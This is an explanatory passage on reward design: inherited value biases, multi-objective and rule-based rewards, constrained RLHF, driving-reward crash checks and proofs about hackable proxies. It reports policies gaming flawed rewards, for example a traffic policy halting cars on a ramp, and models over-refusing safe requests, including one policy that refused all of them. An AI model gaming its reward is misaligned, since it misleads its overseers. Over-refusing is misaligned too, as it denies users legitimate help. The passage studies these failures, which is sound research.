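Designers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the language model's value biases remain in the reward model. The study used word lists from psychology for two groups of values: agency, which covers achievement and freedom, and communion, which covers love, family and friendship. Across 54 wordings of the question about the greatest or worst thing, Llama-based reward models favoured agency words and Gemma-based ones favoured communion words. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

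The researchers found the same difference in the language models underneath, before any reward training. To compare two language models as if one were the result of training the other, they turned the formula for the best policy around. If training on a reward $r$ turns model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

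The raw difference in log-probabilities gives huge scores to junk tokens. If one model gives a nonsense token a chance of one in a trillion and the other a chance of one in a million, the difference is 13.8, although both models would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities. With this weighting, the imaginary reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting token. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tested.

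They then trained their own reward models on a Llama and a Gemma model, with identical preference data and settings. The gap in values narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Larger data sets reduced the remaining gap, and it largely disappeared between Llama and Gemma with about 100,000 preference pairs or more. The gap between each of them and a third family, Qwen, remained. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

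This is a concrete example of the ambiguity of learned rewards, because the starting model influenced which of the possible rewards the designers got. A person could read every guideline and every comparison in the training data and still fail to predict whether "love" or "freedom" would score higher. The experiments cover very short answers and mostly small models, so it is less certain how far the difference would carry over to a policy's longer answers.

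Looking inside the network does not easily settle such questions. A conventional reward model's score is an exact sum of contributions from its layers. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether such contributions show what drives the score in two models with 8 billion parameters. The test replaced each component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured how much the score changed. Components with larger contributions should have had larger effects, but the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. One plausible reason is that other parts of the network compensate when one part changes. The study is a single-author preprint, and swapping activity can put a network into states it would never reach by itself, but the result is a reason not to assume that the largest contributions to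 a score are what drive it.

### One score for each criterion

Some designers build the breakdown into the reward model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, ArmoRM, which gives each answer 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network called a gate assigns each score a weight based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

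The developers froze the weights of an existing preference model with 8 billion parameters. They then fitted 19 linear formulas to its internal features, using data in which raters had scored each criterion separately, and finally trained the gate on ordinary preference pairs. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the preference model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

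The separate scores can show a designer which criterion made one answer score higher than another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a designer who learns that 60% of an answer's score came from its length, and would therefore know that something was wrong.

But the name of a score doesn't establish what it measures. Most of ArmoRM's scores turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity, so an answer could look more "helpful" simply by being longer. Wang and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

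$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation zero across a reference data set. A score can still favour long answers on medical questions and short ones on programming questions if the two effects cancel out. The gate, which sets the weights, is also as opaque as any other network. ArmoRM was one of the ten models in the 2025 token search, where it ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, above every other item from Wikipedia. Its 19 sensible criteria give a reader no reason to expect this ranking.

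Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, replaced the gate with fixed weights that anyone can read. They chose ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination, and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of answers under each rule. They then noticed that a rule was worse at picking the answer people preferred when its ratings were spread more evenly over the scale. Entropy measures this spread: it is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

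$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

ENCORE was correct on 88.5% of RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a learned gate. With a different starting model, it scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random weights.

These weights are transparent, but they don't measure reliability directly. An invented set of three rules shows the difference:

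| Rule | Ratings | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Every answer gets a 1 | 0 | 46% |
| Always right | The better answer in each pair gets 1, the worse gets 0 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Random | Five ratings, equally common and unrelated to quality | 1.61 | 21% |

The formula correctly gives the random rule the least weight, but it gives the most weight to a rule that scores every answer the same. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that ordinary preference training gives high-entropy rules almost no weight, but the proof assumes that these rules don't rate the better answer higher. A rule can use the whole scale evenly and still rate the better answer higher in every pair. The evidence for ENCORE is therefore its results with these ten rules.

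It is less clear whether scoring each rule separately helps in itself. Some RewardBench questions look dangerous but are harmless, so the reward should be higher for an answer than for a refusal. A conventional preference model with the same starting weights as ENCORE got 60.0% of these right, the ten rules with equal weights got 70.4%, and ENCORE got 72.4%. With the other starting model, the conventional model got 78.0%, ENCORE 68.8% and the equally weighted rules 42.0%. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of separate scoring, because the rule scores came from the large Llama model's ratings, while the conventional models learned from preference labels. Like the ArmoRM results, the figures come from prepared answers, and no policy was trained on the scores.

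### When a language model applies the rule

A plain-language rule applied by a grader is the hardest case to classify. One of the rules in *ENCORE* is that a response "should not stereotype based on race, gender, or sexual orientation." Anyone can read this rule. But if a student asks which stereotypes appeared in 1950s advertising and the response lists them, a reader can't tell from the rule whether the grader will count the list as a violation, because that depends on the grader's weights.

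People and model graders can disagree substantially even about simple distinctions. When Kim and Seo checked 100 of GPT-4's decisions about whether a question was open-ended, they agreed with about 83%. Their reward uses that decision to determine whether a longer answer scores higher, so it may have encouraged the wrong kind of answer for about one question in six. Turning off random sampling, as Wang and Xiong did for AutoRule's verifier, makes a grader's verdicts repeatable but no easier to predict.

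A grader's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of case. Li and colleagues tested several language models as safety judges without further training. GPT-4o chose the better answer 80.8% of the time overall, but 95.6% of the time on harmless requests that look dangerous and 39.0% on a set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may well do better, but the spread shows why a designer needs to test a grader on the kinds of case the policy will encounter.

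Li and colleagues counted a rating under one of ENCORE's rules as accurate if it favoured the answer that people preferred overall. This makes the accuracy of individual rules hard to interpret, because a grader could apply a privacy rule perfectly and still look inaccurate if people preferred the other answer for an unrelated reason. To measure how well a grader applies a rule, researchers need people to judge the same answers by that rule.

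Many graders also write out their reasons, but, as with the critiques that *EnGRICH* grades, those reasons may not be the ones that produced the score. A researcher could test this by editing the answer. If a grader marks an answer down for an unsupported claim, the researcher can remove the claim and see whether the score rises, then restore it, change only the tone, and see whether the score stays the same. Revel and colleagues ran a similar rewriting experiment on a reward model that gives no reasons, and a change of tone was enough to alter some of its choices.

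## Can designers correct behaviour by editing the reward?

Designers may be able to correct a policy by editing the reward afterwards, even when nobody can predict what a reward will produce. An edit should work quickly and affect only the behaviour it targets, but training can easily change other behaviour too. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for making a language model's behaviour agree with its own explanations of that behaviour, such as its explanation of when it should refuse a request. Training only the behaviour to fit the explanations raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary, non-toxic requests from 1% to 10%.

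### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI developed Rule Based Rewards partly because human labels are slow to correct. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give the example of annotators who ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Removing such a preference from a learned reward often means relabelling old data or collecting more.

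Their method starts from a written policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of response. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content get a brief apology and a refusal. Messages from people who want to harm themselves get a gentler refusal that acknowledges their feelings. Safe requests, including those to classify or summarise harmful text, get a full answer. The researchers then break each ideal response into propositions, which are yes/no statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". They found that language models judge single statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

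For each proposition $i$, a grader answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. Five more numbers estimate how likely the response is to belong to broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". The total reward adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score from a learned model of helpfulness:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

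The written policy determines which of two responses is better, and the researchers fit the weights $w_i$ to reproduce that ranking. They use a hinge loss, which for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - r_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and take only two propositions, with invented numbers:

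| Response | Helpfulness score | Judgmental? | Disallowed content? | Total with weights −1.1 and −3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

The helpfulness model alone ranks the instructions first. With the two weights, each response leads the next by exactly one point, so the loss is zero and larger weights would not reduce it further. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules are meant to enforce safety without changing the total more than necessary, so that the learned reward can still guide qualities such as writing style.

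The method needs little human labelling. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. To fit the weights, they had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, the four responses were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response were enough.

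### How the rules compared with human safety data

Mu and colleagues trained three policies, each about the size of GPT-4. One used only the helpfulness data, one added safety data from experienced annotators, and one added the rules. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
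|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human safety data was the safest. The policy trained with the rules ranks first only on F1, the harmonic mean of the other two columns, which treats them as equally important. On F1, even the policy with no safety data beats the one trained on human safety data. Compared with human data, the rules lowered over-refusal by 12.3 percentage points and raised unsafe responses by 2.7. A designer who considers one point of unsafe responses worse than about 4.5 points of over-refusal would therefore prefer the human data.

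The choice looks closer on other tests. On 198 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, the policy with human data did not refuse 95.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the policy with rules. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 99.8% of the human-data policy's responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the policy with rules and 69.3% for the helpfulness-only policy. OpenAI's rule grader made these judgements, but the human-data policy also scored three to four points higher on safety with two other automated checkers.

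The rules had little effect on the other abilities the researchers measured. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 74.4% with rules and 75.9% without safety training, a difference within the margin of error. Scores on three other capability tests differed by less than a point.

### The reward model that favoured refusals

The human-data policy in the table was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

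Mu and colleagues traced the problem to their annotation instructions. Annotators had to collect four varied responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7, but nobody had told them how often the responses to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal as a bad example. The training data therefore presented refusals as good responses three times as often as it presented them as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as high as a helpful answer. Although safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, this imbalance made the policy refuse everything.

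To repair it, the researchers wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the imperfect responses with a refusal from the list, so that the training data ranked a refusal below the ideal answer. They then retrained the reward model and the policy. In the human evaluation, the new policy still refused about 15% of safe requests.

Direct rules avoid this fault because they score whatever the policy writes during training. If the policy refuses a safe request, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls, even if no labelled example contains a similar refusal. A learned reward model has to learn that penalty from its training comparisons, and it can get it wrong when the comparisons are unbalanced.

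The rules depend on each request being labelled correctly. An automated system decided which prompts the policy should answer, and human labels matched 85% of those decisions. When the system labels a dangerous request as safe, the rule penalises the refusal that the designers wanted.

The episode also shows that designers can correct a learned reward, in this case with about 50 sentences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that blaming over-refusal on the training method itself is inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines for selecting data also shaped the outcome. It describes changing the training data as the accepted remedy.

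The stronger argument for rules is that designers can change them quickly. Mu and colleagues discovered the imbalance only after a full training run, and correcting human data can mean discarding labels and collecting new ones. By contrast, improving the grader's instructions changes every score at once. OpenAI, which has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, says it can modify or add rules without extensive retraining. But a policy that has already finished training has to train on the new reward before its behaviour changes.

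### How precisely the rules can change behaviour

Mu and colleagues came closest to testing correction directly when they added their rules to reward models that already caused over-refusal. The rules cut over-refusals by 16% with the repaired human-data reward model. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, they cut over-refusals by 10% and also made the policy safer. Rules can therefore counteract a fault in a learned reward, but the researchers added all the rules at once, so the results don't show how precise a single edit is. The researchers do not report changing one proposition, retraining, and checking whether everything else stayed the same.

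Mu and colleagues corrected some behaviour by changing the training prompts instead of the reward. The policy's responses to people in distress initially had the wrong style, and including more such prompts in training improved them without worsening the other safety measures. By contrast, changing the balance between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer either made the policy safer but increased over-refusal, or did the reverse. A designer who sees bad behaviour therefore has to work out whether the reward is wrong or the policy was trained on too few requests of that kind.

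Whether an edit works also depends on how accurately the grader applies it. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.63% of the time on average, while three progressively smaller ones managed 74.84%, 68.05% and 43.78%, the last of which is worse than chance. Policies trained with smaller graders stayed about as safe but refused more safe requests. A designer could therefore write the right rule and still get the wrong behaviour because the grader cannot apply it. The largest grader was nearly perfect at spotting threats and insults, but it was right only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request.

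Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. An ideal response earned 1 point, a response with minor style faults earned a third of a point, and a response with disallowed content lost 1 point. A second version multiplied all the weights by ten. The hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than the fitted ones, but the larger weights made the policy about as safe as human data did, and with fewer over-refusals than human data. In any weighted sum, the right size for a weight depends on how far apart the other scores are.

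In the researchers' safety experiments, the desired behaviour breaks down into statements that are easy to judge. They say the method may be harder to apply to a subjective task such as writing a high-quality essay, where defining explicit rules takes considerable effort. For essays, they suggest using a rule for something specific, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for coherence. They also warn that replacing human judges with a language model reduces human oversight and could magnify the model's biases.

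### The crash rates in driving rewards

Badly chosen weights matter more when the policy controls a car. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks to find such errors before anyone trains a policy, and applied them to published driving rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result or example |
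|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, such as staying in the lane centre, instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping |
| Order of outcomes | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
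| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | A racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same thing | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | Weights that designers adjusted until training gave good results | All 8 teams that described their process |
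| Incomplete description | Missing details about the reward or the task | Only 1 of 10 papers gave them all |

The risk check is worth working through, using a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points for every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing covers 20 metres in 4 seconds. It therefore scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit scores −1. If $p$ is the chance of crossing safely, driving and staying put score the same on average when

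$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

This gives $p = 0.835$, so the reward favours driving over waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. At that rate, the car completes about five crossings and crashes halfway through the next, which amounts to one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. The comparison makes the intersection reward look somewhat more lenient than it is, because crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving an average 20 metres of road. The break-even rate also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, since a car that never crashes still scores highest. But it shows that the reward gives designers no reason to reject a policy that nobody would allow on a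 road.

The obvious edit is to increase the collision penalty. In the intersection example, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 to meet a standard of one crash per 1,000 kilometres, with everything else unchanged. A designer who picks a penalty because it looks large compared with the other reward terms can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

A penalty that large could also stop the car from learning. Early in training, the car drives so badly that staying still may give a higher reward, so it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. They also propose expressing every term in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with published estimates. For example, the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value for preventing one death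 was $11.6 million.

Changing weights cannot fix a reward term that measures the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, but changing the term's weight would still give both the same average score.

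### Recent driving rewards

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most frequently used reward terms. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 50% larger than the one for hitting a vehicle, but still smaller than the reward for arriving. On these terms alone, three arrivals and five collisions with pedestrians add up to zero, the same as staying parked. The full reward also covers speed and progress, so this sum doesn't show how safely the trained car drives.

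Some designers have changed the form of the reward instead of only the weights. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward covers 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. A collision sets the score for the whole period to −5, so the car cannot keep the points it earned for progress just before the crash. Measures of driving quality, such as comfort and keeping to the lane, multiply the progress reward by factors of at most 1, so bad driving makes progress worth less but never turns it into a loss. The collision penalty is still finite. Within a single period, a manoeuvre that earns 1 point when it succeeds would break even with standing still at a crash risk of one in six.

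A limit on the size of a penalty can cause a similar problem. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), which covers coordinating vehicles, uses a safety condition that becomes negative when a car's action brings it too close to danger. The penalty grows with the violation but stops at −1. This cap keeps training signals to a manageable size, but once a violation reaches it, making the violation worse doesn't increase the penalty. The design also averages the penalties over the other vehicles, so a car that dangerously cuts off one of its ten neighbours gets an average penalty of only −0.1.

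Designers can also discourage crashes without an explicit penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a collision penalty with a signal from a model that interprets images and text. The researchers report that the car still learned to drive safely when they set the penalty to zero and gave no reward after a collision. Ordinary driving earns up to 1 point per step, so a car that crashes loses all the reward it would have earned later.

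### Penalties and constraints

Enough reward elsewhere can always outweigh a fixed penalty for a violation. In the medicine example, the very friendly answer with the wrong dose scored 2.6 and the correct, friendly answer scored 1.0. A penalty of 2 for a wrong dose lowers the first score to 0.6, so the correct answer ranks higher. But if a later version of the reward model gives the dangerous answer 4.0, the same penalty lowers it only to 2.0, and it ranks above the correct answer again. The designer would have to notice this and find a new penalty.

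A constraint instead excludes policies that exceed a limit, however much reward they earn. Write $c$ for a cost, such as 1 for a wrong dose and 0 otherwise, and $d$ for the highest average cost that the designer accepts:

$$\text{maximise the average of } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average of } c \le d$$

Training algorithms usually handle this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the problem into

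$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\text{average of } r - \lambda\,(\text{average of } c - d)\Big]$$

The bracket has the form of a reward with a penalty, but the designer sets the limit $d$ and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$. Suppose the limit is 5% and the policy gives a wrong dose 45% of the time. With a step size of 1, each update adds 0.40 to $\lambda$. If the policy hasn't improved after five updates, $\lambda$ has reached 2.0, enough to rank the correct answer first. If the dangerous answer's score later rises to 4.0 and wrong doses become common again, $\lambda$ rises until the correct answer is back in first place. Once the policy is comfortably within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness.

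Implementations differ in how they update $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies this method to models that handle both images and text, updates the logarithm of $\lambda$ to keep $\lambda$ positive. It estimates the current cost from a moving average and divides the training objective by $1+\lambda$. Helpfulness and safety have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and helpfulness has a tenth of the total weight at $\lambda = 9$.

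The step size for $\lambda$ still needs tuning, but *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, points out that this choice matters less than the choice of penalty. A bad step size can lead to a poor solution, but it doesn't change the problem being solved, as a bad penalty does. In one experiment, penalties spanning six orders of magnitude all failed to produce the desired 70% level. The constrained method can reach such a target in a single run with a suitable rule for updating $\lambda$.

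Limiting how often an error may occur makes behaviour easier to control than penalising the error in the reward, because the limit has a clear meaning. A designer can use medical judgement to decide that at most 5% of doses may be wrong, but choosing a penalty of 2 means guessing the scale of the reward model's scores.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to language models. For each pair of responses, annotators judged separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. They also marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions raised agreement between annotators to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

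One network learned a helpfulness reward from these labels and another learned a harmfulness cost. An ordinary preference model has no natural zero, so a designer cannot use its score directly as a limit. Dai and colleagues gave the cost model a zero by also training it on the safe and unsafe labels. In effect, they compared every response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

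Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, over three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On a chess-style Elo scale, human ratings rose by 238 points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, so the policy had not simply learned to refuse everything. New data and new prompts contributed to these gains, so the gains do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

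Dai and colleagues also trained policies with fixed penalties, using the helpfulness reward minus the cost multiplied by 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Small weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and large ones did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the policy less than the constrained method, which adjusts the weight during training. GPT-4 judged these results, and a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have found a better fixed weight. Even so, that search would have taken several training runs, while the constrained method needed only one.

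### What the constraint guarantees

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They could not enforce this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. This weakens the claim that nothing can outweigh a constraint. Although extra helpfulness cannot make up for exceeding the limit, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. For example, three responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +3 have an average cost of zero, which meets a limit of zero even though one of the four is harmful. A designer can set a lower limit, but this does not rule out individual harmful responses.

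A model that meets a safety constraint during training may still violate it later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a stated probability.

Constrained training also takes more resources. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF requires a reward model and a cost model as well as the policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. A designer could then correct that balance without retraining the policy, which would remove the delay that affects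 both rules and human data.

A more basic weakness is that someone still has to measure the cost. A program can do this reliably for collisions in a simulator. But *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) needs a cost that rises before the car hits anything, so it uses a learned estimate of which situations are still safe. The paper uses a constraint because reward shaping alone gives no formal guarantee against catastrophe. However, if the estimate wrongly marks a situation as safe, the constraint does not protect the car there.

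Language models have the same problem. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified responses as safe or unsafe with 85.83% accuracy, so it misclassified about one in seven. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that Safe RLHF's cost model can mark harmless answers as unsafe because of particular words. Such errors would push a policy towards over-refusal, and lowering the limit would make this worse. Missing a harmful answer is more dangerous. If the cost model did not detect the wrong dose in the medicine example, that answer's cost would be 0, so it would not raise $\lambda$, and training would favour the answer as if the constraint did not exist.

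## Which kind of reward fails worse when it is wrong?

Every kind of reward has blind spots, not only a learned cost model. The harm they do depends on how easily designers can find the error, how far training can exploit it, and what it looks like while training is under way. Written rules and learned models tend to go wrong in different ways:

| Error | How designers can find it | What training can do with it | What shows during training |
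|---|---|---|---|
| A rule leaves something out | Read the rule and ask what is missing | Sacrifice the missing quality for reward | Reward rises while an unscored quality, such as relevance, falls |
| A rule rejects a valid answer | Read a sample of rejected answers | Teach the policy to avoid that wording | Reward stays below true accuracy |
| A learned model overrates an unfamiliar output | Search for it deliberately, since it is rare before training | Make the output common | Reward jumps while a separate measure drops |
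| A learned model rewards an accidental feature | Rewrite answers and compare the scores | Push the feature to an extreme | Answers grow steadily longer or warmer |

False negatives usually do less damage than false positives. Suppose a policy generates 16 answers to one question and 4 are correct. If the checker rejects one correct answer because of its wording, that answer gets an advantage of −0.48 and the other three correct answers get +2.08. The policy learns to avoid the wording, and the error then does almost no harm. If the checker rejects all four, the policy learns nothing from the question. But if the checker accepts a single opening bracket as an answer, the bracket succeeds every time, while a real attempt succeeds only a quarter of the time. Training then favours the bracket until the policy stops solving problems.

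### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks policies the same way as the intended reward. Their proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends on the current step but not on earlier ones. The set of possible policies must also contain one whose action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, doesn't avoid this result, because both sets still contain such a policy.

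In the courier example, the true and learned rewards both give 0 for a lost parcel and 10 for an early delivery, but an on-time delivery is worth 9 under the true reward and 1 under the learned one. A gamble between an early delivery and a lost parcel has the same average under both rewards. To match an on-time delivery, the gamble needs a 90% chance of an early delivery under the true reward, but only a 10% chance under the learned one. Any gamble with a chance between these two is therefore worse than an on-time delivery under the true reward and better under the learned one. This conflict disappears only if both rewards place the on-time delivery at the same point between the other two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to every policy, so the two rewards must rank all policies alike to avoid such conflicts. This argument assumes that policies can toss a coin at the start and stick to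 the result. Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for policies without memory.

Skalse and colleagues showed that some useful unhackable proxy does exist if the policy can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, like the cleaning robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition of that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward that isn't constant ranks the policies either in one order or in its exact reverse, so a proxy can't partially match the true reward. Language models choose words with adjustable probabilities, so this exception is of little help to their designers.

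*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues largely concede this. Under the definition, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, even though no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem also doesn't show which kind of reward fails worse, since a hand-written proxy is as unlikely to match the intended ranking as a learned one. Its practical lesson is that designers have to limit the policies available or the amount of optimisation, and check the trained policy before they use it.

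### A small average error can do great harm

A reward model can score nearly every answer correctly and still train a bad policy. In an invented example, a model gives three kinds of answers to medical questions: half are correct and worth 1, 49.9% are useless and worth 0, and 0.1% are charming but dangerous and worth −1. The learned reward scores the first two kinds perfectly but gives the dangerous kind a 2. It is wrong by 3 points on one answer in a thousand, so its average error is 0.003. Only about one in 500 random pairs of answers includes a dangerous one, so the error would barely change the result of an ordinary accuracy test.

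The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of dangerous answers | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

Moderate training helps, but further training on the same reward produces a policy that is almost always dangerous. Regret is the difference in true value between the best possible policy and the policy the designer gets. Here it reaches 1.96 out of a possible 2, even though the average error under the starting model never changed. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows more generally that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret.

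One remedy is pessimism, or lowering the score of any answer for which there is little data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the plain Bradley-Terry fit can fail where one trained on a pessimistic fit succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

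The arithmetic in the table would be the same if a written rule, rather than a network, had scored the dangerous answer too high. The two kinds of reward differ in how many such answers exist and how easily training finds them, which only experiments can determine.

### Hand-written rewards and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each flawed reward and evaluated the policies on the true reward. Some flawed rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights (misweighting). Others used the wrong quantity to stand for a concept, such as average speed for the absence of congestion (ontological error). One measured the right thing in too small an area (scope error).

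As the policies grew larger, five of the nine flawed rewards led to lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was the average speed of the cars and the true objective included a short average commute. Small policies let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger policies stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed went up because the cars already on the highway outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to brake. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

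Three of the four ontological errors did harm, compared with one of the four misweightings. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer than wrong terms, and the count also depends on what the researchers varied. One misweighted Atari reward did no harm as policies grew, but it lowered the true reward when training ran long enough.

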